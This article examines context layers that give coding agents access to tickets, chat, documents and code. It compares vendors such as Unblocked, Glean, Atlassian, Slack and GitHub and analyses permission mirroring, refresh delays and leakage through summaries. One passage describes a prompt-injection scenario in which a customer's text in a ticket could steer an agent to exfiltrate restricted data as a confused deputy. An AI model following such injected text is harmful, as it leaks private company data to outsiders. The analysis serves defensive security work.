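# Context layers for engineering teams: giving coding agents access to tickets, chat and code, and the risks to security and privacy

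## What a context layer is and who sells one

A context layer is software that gathers information from a company's work systems and supplies it to AI agents. For an engineering team, those systems are typically Jira or Linear for tickets, Slack or Microsoft Teams for chat, Confluence or Notion for documents, and GitHub or GitLab for code. The agents are mostly coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which read, write and run code, and call other tools, to finish tasks set by developers. With a context layer, a coding agent can look up the ticket behind a bug or the discussion that led a team to drop a design. Engineers and vendors disagree about how much this helps and how to contain the risk, since the agent may also gain access to private messages and customer data, and outsiders can sometimes influence what it does.

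The term is loose. In *The Context Layer*, Pilarinos (2026) dates its informal use to 2024 and sets four conditions for it. The software must draw on several kinds of source, fetch facts when the agent needs them instead of loading everything at the start, show where sources contradict each other, and check permissions on every query. In Pilarinos's view, code search and general company-wide search don't meet these conditions. Dennis Pilarinos is the chief executive of Unblocked, a Vancouver firm that sells a context layer for engineers, and the definition includes Unblocked but excludes Glean, a much larger rival that grew out of company-wide search. Most sellers use the term more broadly, and the market is easier to follow using their broader meaning.

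### What the code leaves out

A repository, the store that holds a project's code and its past versions, shows what a program does and who changed which line. It records the reasons less consistently, because some developers explain them in comments and in the notes that accompany each change, but many don't. Pilarinos's account of where the rest end up is plausible, though it has a commercial purpose. Design decisions are in documents, constraints in chat, and past failures in incident reports. The rationale for a change is often in the discussion of a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. Tickets record what somebody originally wanted.

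*Building agents is trivial now, context is the next frontier* (Ng, 2026) describes an agent that added detail to tickets and recommended a plausible fix it had found in the code. The fix would have repeated an outage, because the agent didn't have the team's reason for disabling that code. Jeff Ng is a founding engineer at Unblocked, and most published testimony on this point comes from similar sources. Pablo Vallejo, an engineering manager at the software company Clio, told Unblocked that a codebase is always behind where the team wants to go, and that the real architectural decisions happen in Slack. Clio's chief executive is also an investor in Unblocked, according to BetaKit's *Unblocked raises $27.5 million Series A*.

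Context layers exist because some of the reasons behind the code never reach the repository, and an agent can't tell from the code which ones are missing. Unblocked goes further and claims that the answer "almost never lives in the code", which is too strong. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, ranks reading and searching files as the most basic and powerful way for a coding agent to get context. One firm, Concho AI, even sells a product that works from source code alone.

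Giving the agent everything isn't a solution either. A model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the developer's request, the files it has opened, its search results and its own earlier output. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are chunks of text a few letters long (unrelated to the OAuth tokens below). The Thoughtworks memo warns that too much context makes an agent less effective and that the excess costs money. Pilarinos, relying on forum posts and a blogger's write-ups, estimates that a setup that loads its material in advance uses roughly 71,000 tokens before the developer types anything, while one that fetches material on demand uses a few thousand. These figures are rough, but they show why context layers depend on retrieval, which means finding the few passages relevant to a task and putting only those into the window.

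### Connections and permissions

Tickets, messages and documents come from source systems such as Jira and Slack. A connector lets a context layer or an agent read from or write to one of these systems. Connectors used to be custom-built for each pairing of application and tool, so five AI applications and ten tools could need fifty connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces the pairings with a common interface. Each application and each tool implements it once, so the same setup needs only fifteen implementations. An MCP server is a program that provides a connection through this interface, either on the developer's own machine or over the network.

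Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released MCP in November 2024. In early 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Manufact raises $6.3M to help developers connect AI agents* (2026) described it as a universal standard, and the Thoughtworks memo from the same month reported that all common coding assistants supported it. But the memo also noted that some teams were replacing MCP servers with written instructions that teach an agent to use ordinary command-line tools.

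MCP carries requests and answers, but it doesn't determine which of two contradictory documents is right or combine material from ten systems into one reply. Pilarinos compares it to HTTP, a protocol that web applications run on but that isn't itself a web application. This description of MCP is accurate, though Unblocked and Glean both have an interest in the distinction, because a customer who thought MCP servers were enough would have no reason to buy from either.

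Each connection also needs a credential, such as an OAuth token, which lets one application act on a user's account in another without the user's password. The token's scope is the set of actions and data it allows. For example, a token might permit reading tickets but not editing them. The source system also keeps an access-control list, which records who may read or change each item. An agent using a user's token can therefore read an item only if the token's scope covers it and the list gives the user read access.

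Vendors usually promise permission mirroring, which means the agent can see exactly what its user may see in each source system. According to Glean's developer guide, *Remote MCP Server*, each person uses their own Glean access. LinearB, which sells statistics about how engineering teams work, has each person sign in through OAuth and returns only the data that their role and team allow. But for AI applications that can't use OAuth, LinearB's documentation says an administrator may supply a single key that covers the whole organisation, in which case the agent's access no longer follows any one person's permissions.

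### One request, from prompt to pull request

An invented example, similar to Ng's, combines these parts. A shop sometimes pays customers the same refund twice. A developer gives a coding agent the ticket and asks for a fix. The ticket includes a complaint that a customer typed into a web form, which the support software copied into the ticket word for word. The code has a check against duplicate refunds that somebody has switched off, and switching it back on looks like the fix.

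It would be a mistake, because months earlier that check froze the refund service on a busy weekend. The engineers on duty worked out the cause in a private Slack channel. The proper fix is to give every refund a unique key, so that the bank's system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This follows from the payment design, which is on a restricted Confluence page. The developer can read both the channel and the page, but most of the company's other engineers can read neither, though they can all read the repository.

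The request passes through the following points at which somebody, or some piece of software, decides about access.

1. The developer connects the agent to the company's systems. This settles whose rights the agent will have, the developer's own or those of a shared account, and how wide the scope of each token is. An administrator has usually chosen beforehand which MCP servers employees may connect at all.
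2. The agent reads the repository. GitHub checks the developer's access, and the agent's own settings determine which folders, commands and network addresses are open to it.
3. The agent fetches the ticket. Jira checks that the developer may read it. No comparable check applies to the person who wrote the complaint: the customer has no account in Jira, and the customer's words reach the agent anyway.
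4. The context layer looks for the cause and finds the thread in the private channel. If it keeps a shared index, a searchable copy of data from many source systems, it must judge from its own records whether the developer is a member. If it sends a live query, Slack answers at that moment and makes the decision itself.
5. The context layer finds the payment design. Confluence restricts pages by a different rule from the one Slack uses for channels, so a layer that covers both has to apply each rule correctly.
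6. The passages enter the context window, which means that they go to whichever company runs the model. Contracts govern what that company may keep. The access-control lists stay behind in the source systems, and by default nothing in the window enforces them: a sentence from the restricted page is now text like any other.
7. The agent acts. It edits files and runs tests, and it may look up the bank's documentation on the web or post a comment on the ticket. The tools it has available, and the scope of its tokens, set the limit. A web request can carry data out of the company.
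8. The agent opens a pull request. Its description explains why the old check should stay off, probably by summarising the private thread. Everyone with access to the repository can read it.
9. A colleague reviews the change and merges it, and the explanation joins the permanent history of the project.

Every read in this sequence was legitimate, and permission mirroring would have allowed all of them. Yet the contents of a private channel still reached engineers who were never in it. Mirroring controls only what the agent may read, so a company can set it up correctly and still give no thought to who reads what the agent writes.

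The customer's complaint carries a separate risk, prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in material it reads as an instruction. The form on the shop's website lets anyone put text into a ticket, so a hostile customer could use it to try to steer the agent. The customer can't open the payment design, but the agent can because the developer can. If the attack works, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program that someone without its access rights induces to misuse them. The attacker's aim would probably be exfiltration, which means moving data to someone who is not entitled to it, for instance through a comment that the ticket system forwards to the customer or a request to an outside web address. The summary in the pull request also moved data to people who had no right to it, though no attacker was involved.

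### The market in late 2026

The sellers fall into groups according to what they had before coding agents arrived. Independent firms had search or question-answering tools. Unblocked launched publicly in October 2023 with a tool that answered developers' questions using information from Slack and GitHub, BetaKit reported. Techcouver (2025) reported in May that the company had raised US$20 million. In April 2026 Unblocked opened its MCP server to all customers, after noticing that agents were asking a growing share of the questions. It counts 54 connected tools, though some of these are hosted by other vendors and Unblocked only queries them for the customer. Its MCP tools are read-only.

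Glean is older and far bigger. Arvind Jain, a former Google search engineer, started it in early 2019 as a search engine for companies' internal information (Dina, 2026, *‘Very easily replaceable’*). Customers can now use Glean through Claude instead of Glean's own application, and Claude then queries Glean rather than searching each system in turn. Glean builds its indexes from more than 100 data sources and was promoting its MCP servers to engineers by September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a $150 million funding round in June 2025 and a valuation of $7.2 billion. Glean (2026) reported that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, passed $300 million in May 2026. In the same announcement, it praised its own "durable competitive moat" and predicted that its context layer would become more deeply embedded with every agent a customer built on it. In September,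 Jain told Dina that Glean did not want to win through lock-in. Buyers may want to check that claim against their contracts.

Concho AI is the newcomer, launched in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Concho AI turns enterprise codebases into a knowledge layer for AI agents* (2026) describes software that analyses an application in advance and builds a map of its architecture and business rules, which agents can query over MCP. One customer, the medical-technology firm Clearwave, has more than 12 million lines of tangled code in its main product, according to Concho's chief technology officer. Such a map can show what old code does, but not the reasons its programmers gave only in conversation. In the refund case, Concho would presumably find the disabled check and miss the frozen service.

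The companies that own work systems, by contrast, already hold the data. Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence, brought its Rovo MCP Server to general release in February 2026. *Rovo MCP Server Formalizes AI Access to Enterprise Work Data* (Ashley, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and VS Code among the outside applications that can use it to read, search and write data. In May, Atlassian gave coding agents access to its Teamwork Graph, a map of how people, tickets and documents relate (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Atlassian says the graph covers more than 100 outside tools, so the company no longer offers only its own data. Slack executive Jaime DeLanghe argued in an interview with LinearB that Slack's channels are already a context layer, which stays current because people keep talking in them. GitHub, which holds code, reviews and issues, also has an MCP server.

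LinearB belongs to a third group, firms that measure engineering work. Its Agentic Studio, launched on 2 November 2026, joins data from code repositories and project trackers (Wheatley, 2026, *With Agentic Studio, LinearB provides the critical context*). Agents can use it to find out who owns a piece of code, how often developers have had to redo it and which incidents it has been part of. It records how work proceeds more than why anyone chose a design. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken used it to trace its slow code reviews to time zones.

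| Seller | What it connects | Launch | Funding or list price | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unblocked | Code, tickets, chat, documents, monitoring; 54 tools | October 2023; MCP server April 2026 | $20 million round, May 2025; $29 per user a month, billed annually | Funding: BetaKit. Tools and price: seller's own |
| Glean | Systems across the whole company; 100+ sources | Founded 2019; MCP servers by September 2025 | $150 million round, June 2025 | Funding: Fortune. Sources: seller's own |
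| Concho AI | Source code | July 2026 | – | SiliconANGLE |
| Atlassian | Jira, Confluence, Bitbucket; 100+ outside tools | MCP server February 2026; Teamwork Graph for coding agents May 2026 | – | Dates: Ashley and SiliconANGLE. Tools: seller's own |
| Slack | Channels and threads | – | – | – |
| GitHub | Code, reviews, issues | – | – | – |
| LinearB | Code repositories, project trackers, incidents | Agentic Studio November 2026 | $29 or $59 per user a month, billed annually | Date: Wheatley. Price: seller's own |
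| In-house builds | Whatever the company connects | – | Engineers' time | – |

List prices understate the smallest possible bill when a plan requires a minimum number of users. In LinearB's *Pricing*, the cheaper plan requires at least 50 users, or $17,400 a year, and the more expensive plan requires at least 100, or $70,800 a year.

A company can also build its own context layer. Pilarinos writes that several large engineering organisations have done so, but doesn't name any. Pilarinos considers storage and search easy compared with keeping connectors up to date and enforcing permissions across systems that define them differently, and says most in-house projects shrink to search over a single source. As a vendor, Pilarinos has an interest in saying this, but both difficulties are real, and buyers pay vendors to handle them.

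How much permission checking a buyer gets may depend on the plan. Pilarinos defines a context layer as including permission checks on every query, and calls a product without them a compliance violation with a chat interface. Unblocked lists "Data Shield permission enforcement" among the extras of its Enterprise plan, which has no published price. Its price list also mentions permissions-aware data access as a feature, so the $29 plan may well include some checking. A team on that plan should find out what it covers before connecting a private channel.

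## The case for one shared index that checks permissions on every query

Unblocked and Glean both copy a company's data into a shared index in advance, then check each query against what the person asking is allowed to see. Their case for this starts with how agents search. Pilarinos (2026), in *Finally, everyone is talking about context*, argues that an agent connected to separate MCP servers queries one, gets a plausible answer and stops. Unblocked calls this "satisfaction of search", a term from radiology, where a doctor who finds one problem on an X-ray may overlook a second. In the refund case, an agent that started with the repository would find the disabled check and see no reason to open Slack. Pilarinos attributes this to training that rewards fluent answers and penalizes extra queries. That's plausible, but the essay includes no data on how often agents stop too early, and Unblocked's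 own performance tests are too small to settle the question.

A more thorough agent would still have to reconcile what it found. A wiki page may describe one design and last week's Slack thread may describe another, while the code matches neither. Separate connections return all three, so the agent has to guess which to trust.

A better argument for an index is that some work takes too long to repeat for every question. In *Mergeable by default*, a conference workshop, two Unblocked employees demonstrated a tool that maps who reviews whose code (Werry and Brandon, 2026). Someone asked why an agent with a memory couldn't draw the map itself. Werry agreed that the finished map is small, but making it is slow. Even the simplified workshop version could take 15 minutes to go through Unblocked's own history from the start of 2025. An index does this work once and then updates the result.

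The vendors also argue that one layer is easier to govern. Glean's *Why the AI stack for modern engineering teams requires both coding and context* puts permission rules in a shared layer beneath whatever coding tools a team uses, so a team that moves from Cursor to Claude Code can keep its rules. A shared layer also simplifies auditing. Unblocked offers security teams a feed that records which coding agent connected over MCP, who it was acting for, which tool it called and the result. With ten separate MCP servers, an investigator might have to piece that together from ten logs. This advantage depends on agents going through the layer, so a developer who keeps a direct connection to Jira leaves a gap in the record.

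### From source system to answer

To build the index, software has to read nearly everything. Unblocked's *How a Context Engine Actually Works* usually recommends a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, with broad rights to read each source system. The software imports the history, then listens for webhooks, the notices that a source system sends when something changes. Slack and Jira both drop some webhooks, so the software also checks each source for changes it missed. It splits code at function and class boundaries and stores an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers used to find passages with similar meanings. Unblocked rebuilds the code index behind its question-answering every eight hours on paid plans, but its MCP server reads the main branch directly, so a coding agent gets current code.

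The index also has to identify the user behind each query. A developer may have one name on GitHub, another in Slack and an email address in Jira, and Unblocked merges these accounts into one person. The merged identity determines which permissions apply. It also tells the engine which pull requests are the developer's own, so it can interpret a vague request for "the next widget". If Unblocked can't match someone's account in a protected source, it asks that person to connect the account before it answers, according to the firm's *Data Shield* (its name for permission mirroring). A wrong match would be more serious than a missing one, because the agent could get somebody else's access. Unblocked's changelog lists a fix for a fault in which its MCP service failed to identify the right user when someone signed in with a personal access token.

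Next, the software copies the access-control lists. Glean's developer documentation advises people who write connectors to copy users, groups and memberships separately. It warns that if each group is instead expanded into a list of names on every document, the list is out of date as soon as somebody joins a team. The list is also out of date when somebody leaves, which is more dangerous because that person may keep access. In Microsoft 365, a file normally inherits its folder's permissions but may have its own. DataRobot's *ACL metadata hydration and enforcement* describes how the company's connector handles such files, and notes Microsoft's warning that reading permissions correctly may require full control over every site. A connector may therefore need more access to copy the permissions accurately than to copy the documents.

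The software then links the items. In one of Unblocked's examples, a pull request cites a Jira ticket, a Slack thread discusses the ticket and mentions a design document, and the document links to the service's instructions. A search that can't follow all four links misses the reason for the code. For the refund bug, the links would lead from the disabled check to the change that disabled it, then to the incident thread.

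When a question arrives, several searches run at once. One looks for similar meaning, one looks for exact strings such as error codes, one follows the structure of the code and one collects recent activity. The engine then ranks the combined results. A sample query that Unblocked publishes gives relevance to the task a weight of 0.45, authority 0.35 and recency 0.20. Suppose the engine scores each factor from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores. An outsider's old wiki page that closely matches the question (relevance 0.9, authority 0.3, recency 0.1) scores 0.53. A recent thread by the service's main engineer that matches less closely (0.7, 0.9, 0.8) scores 0.79 and ranks higher. The sample query covers only the past 730 days, so it would miss an outage from three years ago.

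Unblocked judges authority using what it calls an expert graph, which it builds mainly from pull requests and commits. Writing and reviewing code both count, but less as time passes. The graph also helps to resolve conflicts between sources, which simpler rules failed to do. Werry and Brandon recounted that Unblocked first preferred the newest source, and got wrong answers whenever a new document misdescribed the system. It then preferred the code on the main branch, but that code doesn't show what the team plans to build. The engine now weighs several signals and shows both sides when they don't settle the matter. In one internal case, it found two Slack conversations about the same work, one with a proposal from a recent joiner and the other with a different plan from the resident expert. It presented both and explained why the expert's carried more weight. Favoring the expert is probably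 right more often than not, but it puts a newcomer who has spotted a real mistake at a disadvantage.

Finally, the engine trims the material to fit the context window and attaches links, which the agent can follow for more detail. The links matter most when no single source contains the answer. Werry (2026), in *How to Generate Mergeable Code with a Context Engine*, showed an architecture diagram that Unblocked had put together from current code and proposals for future work. Nobody at the company had drawn it, so the links were the only way to check it.

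### Filtering before and after retrieval

A permission check can run before or after the search. If it runs before, the system uses the access rules stored in the index to search only the items the user may read. If it runs after, the system searches everything, takes the best matches and removes those the user may not read.

Filtering after the search can leave very few results. Suppose a user may read 30% of the items, and the filter runs on the top ten results. If each result independently has a 30% chance of being readable, the user gets three on average, with about a 3% chance of getting none and a 15% chance of getting at most one. Fetching 50 candidates instead would leave at least ten readable results about 96% of the time. But results on one subject tend to come from the same few places, so assuming independence is optimistic. If all ten came from one private channel, the user could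 read either all of them or none, and the chance of getting nothing would be 70%.

Filtering first avoids the shortage, because the search returns the ten best items among those the user may read, but it relies on a stored copy of the rules. Filtering afterwards can check permissions in the source system itself, though each check adds a delay. Unblocked keeps synced rules for some sources and makes a real-time check at answer time for others, such as Jira. Using both on the same source looks like the best design. The stored rules would narrow the search, and the live check would then remove only the few items the user had lost access to since the last sync. An item the user had just gained access to would still be missing, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose private data.

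The timing of the permission check also matters. In one account, Unblocked describes a reasoning pass over the retrieved candidates and a permission check before any item appears in a response. If the model read a restricted thread during that pass and the check removed it only afterwards, the model's conclusion could still reflect the thread. In its other account, Unblocked says the filter applies to retrieval itself, which would prevent this. A buyer should ask whether the check runs before the model reads the retrieved items.

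Pilarinos argues that permissions need to be checked at each query, because a check made only when data enters the index would give everyone the access of the least restricted role. That's correct, but a check on every query may still use outdated permissions. For example, a query at noon may apply an access list that the software copied at eleven.

### How long a removed member keeps access

Suppose the index refreshes Slack memberships on the hour, and a manager removes an engineer from a private channel at 10:05. The index lists the engineer as a member until 11:00, so the engineer's agent can still use the channel until then. If removals happen at random times, the delay is half an hour on average and an hour at most, plus the time the software takes to process the update.

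Messages may also reach the index faster than membership changes do. If the index takes in new messages within seconds but refreshes memberships hourly, the engineer's agent could retrieve messages colleagues posted after the engineer was removed from the channel, perhaps about the reason for the removal. In Slack itself, the engineer would have lost access at once.

Glean's *Connector refresh rates* lists default intervals for refreshing users, groups and access information. The average waits below assume that changes happen at random times and that only scheduled refreshes detect them.

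| Source system | Default refresh | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Slack Enterprise, most users | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Slack Enterprise, external users | 3 days | 36 hours |
| Google Drive | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Notion | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Jira | 3 hours | 90 minutes |
| GitLab | 1 day | 12 hours |

Glean presents these as defaults, not guarantees. A crawl can take longer than its interval, and indexing adds more time, though event notifications can shorten the wait where the source supports them. Glean looks for new GitLab content every hour but refreshes identities once a day. The figure for external Slack users also matters because they include people outside the company, whose access the company may want to end quickly.

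The delay also depends on how the access ended. According to an older Glean help page, a crawl of Google Drive that runs every minute detects when someone stops sharing a file, but only the slower identity crawl detects when someone leaves a group. In its standard demonstration, Unblocked revokes access to one document, repeats the question and shows that the document is gone from the answer. This is the easier case, so buyers would learn more by removing a test user from a group. Unblocked enforces membership of private Slack channels at retrieval time, but its documentation doesn't specify whether it queries Slack or a stored list.

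### Faults and default settings

A refresh schedule helps only if the refresh works. Unblocked has fixed a fault that stopped it from updating Confluence group memberships, though the changelog doesn't give the fault's duration or effect. It has also been too restrictive, leaving out Jira issues from projects the user had never contributed to. Unblocked at least publishes such faults, so buyers can ask about them.

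Permission mirroring can still expose files that were private in practice. Google Drive lets people share a file with "anyone with the link", and Unblocked used such files to answer questions from any member who had linked a Google account, even one who had never seen the file. Those members technically had permission, but in practice the files had been private to whoever had the link until a search tool made them easy to find. Unblocked no longer indexes link-shared files and has removed the ones it held.

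Mirroring may also be off. According to Unblocked's *Data Shield*, it is off by default for every source except Slack, including sources that a company connects later. In Unblocked's demonstration video, a user with Data Shield off gets a sensitive Google Drive document in an answer. Another version of *Data Shield* describes a safer arrangement, in which one switch covers all current and future sources unless an administrator chooses them individually. According to that version, Data Shield doesn't cover external websites or Stack Overflow, and every member can see the contents of both.

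Unblocked's *Full Reference* says that Unblocked "inherently respects" existing permissions, but Data Shield is an Enterprise extra. For a team on the cheaper plan, this probably means that private Slack channels are protected but the restricted payment design in Confluence may not be. Confusingly, the architecture article uses the name Data Shield for a filter that removes passwords and other secrets.

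### Summaries and rules built from items with different readers

Permission checks are simplest when an answer draws on whole documents, each with its own access-control list. An index also stores generated content, such as project summaries or rules derived from years of review comments, which has no existing list to copy.

The safe rule is to show a summary only to people who may read every source. If R(i) is the set of people who may read item i, the readers of a summary of n items are R(1) ∩ R(2) ∩ … ∩ R(n). In the refund case, if Ana and Ben can read the Slack channel and Ben and Carla can read the payment design, only Ben may see a summary of both. The audience shrinks quickly as sources are added. In a company of 1,000 people where each source is open to a random 30%, a summary of three sources has about 27 readers and a summary of five has two or three. Permissions in real teams overlap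 much more than that, but a summary of a whole department's work could still have almost no permitted readers.

GraphRAG, a method from Microsoft, has this problem. It groups related items, summarises each group, and then summarises the summaries, so the upper layers mix material with different access permissions. When someone at the workshop asked how a system that respects access rights could create new knowledge, Werry agreed that GraphRAG's layers unavoidably cross permission boundaries. Werry and Brandon mainly recommended summarising within compartments, such as a single repository, and combining the result only with public Slack discussions. If a summary crosses a boundary, the engine can tag it with the groups concerned and retrieve it only for people with the necessary access. The access lists that Glean accepts from connectors can express the strict rule, since an entry can require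 membership of several groups.

Tags control who can read a summary, but they don't update it when a source changes. If somebody deletes a message because it contained something private, a summary made from it may remain until the next rebuild. Werry says Unblocked distils its best practices roughly once a week.

Compartments work well for rules learned from code review. Unblocked looks for recurring advice in review comments and keeps each rule within the repository it came from, partly for access control. Anyone who can read the repository can normally read the comments too, so the rule reveals little that its readers couldn't have found. A related feature learns from replies to Unblocked's own review comments. It limits each rule to a repository, folder, module or type of file, according to Unblocked's *How it works*. Augment Code's *Code Review Memory* describes a rival product that also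 keeps guidance specific to each repository.

Facts about the whole company are harder to handle. Unblocked's *Shared Memories* describes a feature that stores corrections, such as a team having stopped using a deployment tool, and applies them to everyone's answers. The feature draws only on conversations the whole organisation can read. When Data Shield is on, it doesn't search restricted sources to verify a correction, because the result could put restricted material into a note that everyone shares. It stores the correction as one person's claim instead.

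This rule is sound, but it means the lesson from the refund outage could never become a shared memory, however useful to the next engineer, because it came up in a private channel. In Slack, Unblocked lets a person decide whether to share such information. When a channel member's question draws on private messages, Unblocked sends them the answer privately first and posts it elsewhere only if they approve. It gives bots only public material.

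Text that Unblocked writes into other systems needs the same care. Its automatic pull request descriptions now open with the reason for the change, drawn from linked tickets, design documents and conversations. Unblocked turned this on by default for all organisations, and its announcement doesn't mention restricted sources. But for reviews in public repositories, it has stopped using protected sources such as internal documents and Slack.

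Unblocked's *Security and data handling* promises that users see only answers built from material they are already authorised to access. That promise would require the strict rule for stored summaries, but the document doesn't explain how Unblocked applies the promise to them. The workshop and the product pages give more detail. A buyer who cares about this should ask for a written description of what the index derives, from which sources, and who may read each result.

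### A second copy and a large target

Critics object that a shared index makes another copy of a company's most sensitive conversations. Vendors sometimes play this down. Pilarinos (2026), in *How to Build a Context Layer for Your Engineering Org*, says that a context layer requires no duplication of data and indexes systems "in place". According to Unblocked's security page, however, the product ingests and indexes the content that a customer connects. An index that can search by meaning needs at least some stored form of the text, so the security page is the better basis for planning.

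The vendor's better reply is that Unblocked deletes the associated data as soon as a customer removes a repository or an integration, and doesn't let model providers train on customer data. Deleting an individual item is less certain, because the index first has to detect that the item is gone. Unblocked has fixed a bug that let SharePoint documents appear in answers after they were no longer selected for indexing. Turning off Shared Memories stops Unblocked from using the notes but doesn't delete them.

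Some source systems may not allow an index to copy their data. Workato, which sells a similar product, queries Slack live with each user's credentials and states that Slack permits only this kind of search. Unblocked, however, says it continuously takes in messages from the channels a customer selects. The two firms may have different arrangements with Slack, and a buyer should ask what the vendor's arrangement allows, since losing the right to index Slack would make the product much less useful.

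An index is also a large target. Its service accounts can read far more than any one employee can, and it stores together material that a thief would otherwise have to collect from several systems. Glean's SharePoint connector, for example, has read permission for every site, and that permission must belong to the application, not to a signed-in user. The risk is practical, since companies that hold such data or tokens have been breached.

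In reply, Unblocked points to encryption with customer-specific keys and to a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a firm's security controls worked over a period of time. Separate keys help keep one customer's data from another. They offer less protection against an intruder who takes over the running service, because the service must be able to decrypt the data to answer questions. An audit of general controls does not prove that permission mirroring works for a particular Confluence page.

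Enterprise customers can instead run Unblocked on their own infrastructure. This keeps the index inside the company, but the index is just as valuable to an intruder who gets in. Werry still recommends the cloud version because Unblocked can update its connectors and patch software more easily there. A bank with an isolated network would have to let Unblocked's staff work inside it or train its own administrators to run the system.

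## The case for leaving data with the system that owns it

Slack already has the current member list of every private channel, and Confluence has the current restrictions on every page. Much of an indexer's work is copying those records and keeping the copies up to date. Slack, Atlassian and GitHub can more simply let the agent query the source system directly. The source system checks access against its own records at the time of the request, logs the request and returns a few passages, so no outside firm needs a bulk copy.

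Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, promising search that leaves both the data and its permissions in place. Leaving the permissions in place matters at least as much as leaving the data. An engineer who lost access to a channel at 10:05 could still read its messages through an index that updates hourly until 11:00, but a live query at 10:06 would return nothing from the channel. A deleted message should also stop appearing in results immediately.

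The source can also apply rules that an outsider would struggle to copy. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes search results that depend on where somebody asks. A question in a public channel returns only public material, even if the person asking belongs to private channels. A question in a private channel can also return material from that channel, and a question in a channel shared with another company searches only that channel. These rules account for who will read the answer, which permission mirroring by itself doesn't do. But they depend on the question being asked in a Slack channel. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can search everything the developer's token allows and then summarise a private thread in a pull request.

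### A live query, step by step

Suppose the agent working on the refund bug needs to search Slack to find out why somebody switched off the duplicate check. An administrator first has to approve the app that connects the agent to Slack. Slack accepts only apps from its Marketplace, which it reviews, and apps that a customer has built for its own use. The developer then signs in through OAuth, and Slack issues a token for that developer.

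The token's scopes determine which conversations the agent can search. Slack (2026) replaced a single search scope with separate scopes for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group messages. All except the public-channel scope require the user's consent as well as the administrator's, and users can later withdraw their consent. A developer can therefore let the agent search private channels but not direct messages. In the refund case, the agent needs the private-channel scope because the incident thread is in a private channel.

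The agent can now call a search tool on Slack's MCP server, or an intermediary such as Glean can call Slack's search interface for it. When a question concerns Slack, Glean fetches the developer's token from a store and sends the query over an encrypted connection. (The store is worth stealing because it holds tokens for many users.) Slack runs the search as that developer and returns the matching messages, sometimes with a few messages around them. Glean adds user and channel details in memory and displays the result. An agent makes a second call to read the whole thread.

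Slack may miss the thread if the query is worded differently. It searches by meaning only on plans that include Slack AI Search, and only when the query looks like a question. Otherwise it matches keywords. Keyword search treats "plan" and "planning" as the same word but doesn't connect "revenue" with "profit", so a search for "duplicate refund" would miss messages about "double payouts".

Slack forbids developers to store or copy what the search interface returns, and Glean keeps message text out of its long-term index when it queries Slack live. But the text still enters the agent's context window, and often a saved session too. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, the UK environment department's evaluation of GitHub's MCP server, reports that the server keeps no files but that the chat history on the developer's machine contains the code snippets the server fetched. Live queries avoid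 creating one large copy, but they leave many small copies on laptops, which remain after the original message is deleted in Slack.

### The interfaces and their controls

Agents reach Atlassian's Teamwork Graph through the Rovo MCP Server or the Teamwork Graph CLI, a command-line tool with 567 commands. Atlassian reports more than five million tool calls a day on the MCP server. Nearly a third of them write data, so controls on reading cover only part of what agents do. Code Context, a newer feature in open beta, adds source code from GitHub and Bitbucket. It searches by exact text and by meaning across repositories, including ones the developer hasn't downloaded. In a demonstration by Atlassian, an agent with Code Context traced a fault to a second repository and concluded from earlier decisions that the fix belonged there.

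Slack's MCP server lets Claude Code, Cursor and other clients search messages, read complete channel histories, post messages and edit documents. According to Slack's developer documentation, administrators can also allow or deny each outside MCP server that an app connects to Slackbot, Slack's own assistant.

Coding agents could already work in ordinary Slack threads, and Slack Code, launched in August 2026, gives them their own channels. In *Slack Code*, Steigman and Bowman (2026) describe channels that open when someone gives an agent a substantial task. The agent posts code changes and previews there, colleagues can redirect it, and the channel becomes a searchable archive when the work ends. Slack reports that over 70% of these channels open and close within a day. Each channel is created from an existing conversation and carries its context forward (Slack, 2026). A company should test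 what happens when that conversation is private, because the new channel may have more members than the original conversation.

GitHub (2026) offers its MCP server as a hosted service or as software that runs on the developer's machine. The hosted version supports OAuth with short-lived credentials, which GitHub (2025) considers safer than personal access tokens. A read-only mode removes every tool that can make changes, even one the developer has asked for by name. For public repositories, where strangers can post, GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode that shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the code. According to GitHub (2025), the server also scans what an agent sends to public repositories and blocks passwords and other secrets, though most users can override the block.

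| Control | Atlassian's CLI | Slack's MCP server | GitHub's MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | OAuth, short-lived credentials | OAuth, through a registered app | OAuth or a personal access token |
| Limits on actions | Reading and writing without deletion; policy for the whole organisation | Separate scopes for kinds of conversation and for tools | Read-only mode; groups of tools on or off |
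| Approval | Administrator opts in before code indexing | Administrator approves each app; optional limits on network addresses | Allowlist of MCP servers in some Copilot clients |
| Activity log | Command, user and time | MCP events in the audit log | Ordinary audit log |

Some of these controls can be bypassed or cover only some tools. GitHub offers two ways to enforce an allowlist of approved MCP servers. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends a settings file that administrators manage and developers can't override. The other option is a registry run by the company, which developers can bypass by editing a configuration file. When GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced the settings-file version, it worked only in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code. A company whose developers use Claude Code or Cursor needs another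 way to restrict which MCP servers those tools can use.

According to Defra, GitHub's audit log also doesn't distinguish a developer's actions from those of the developer's agent, so if a repository is deleted, the log shows the developer's name either way. Defra recommends detailed logging in the client. That would help, but the evidence would then be on the machine running the client, which an investigator may trust least.

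No source system controls what happens to data after returning it. In its MCP server documentation, Slack advises users to think carefully before connecting other MCP servers at the same time. That's sensible, but most teams would have little use for a coding agent that can read Slack and can't open a pull request on GitHub.

### Slack's 2025 change of terms

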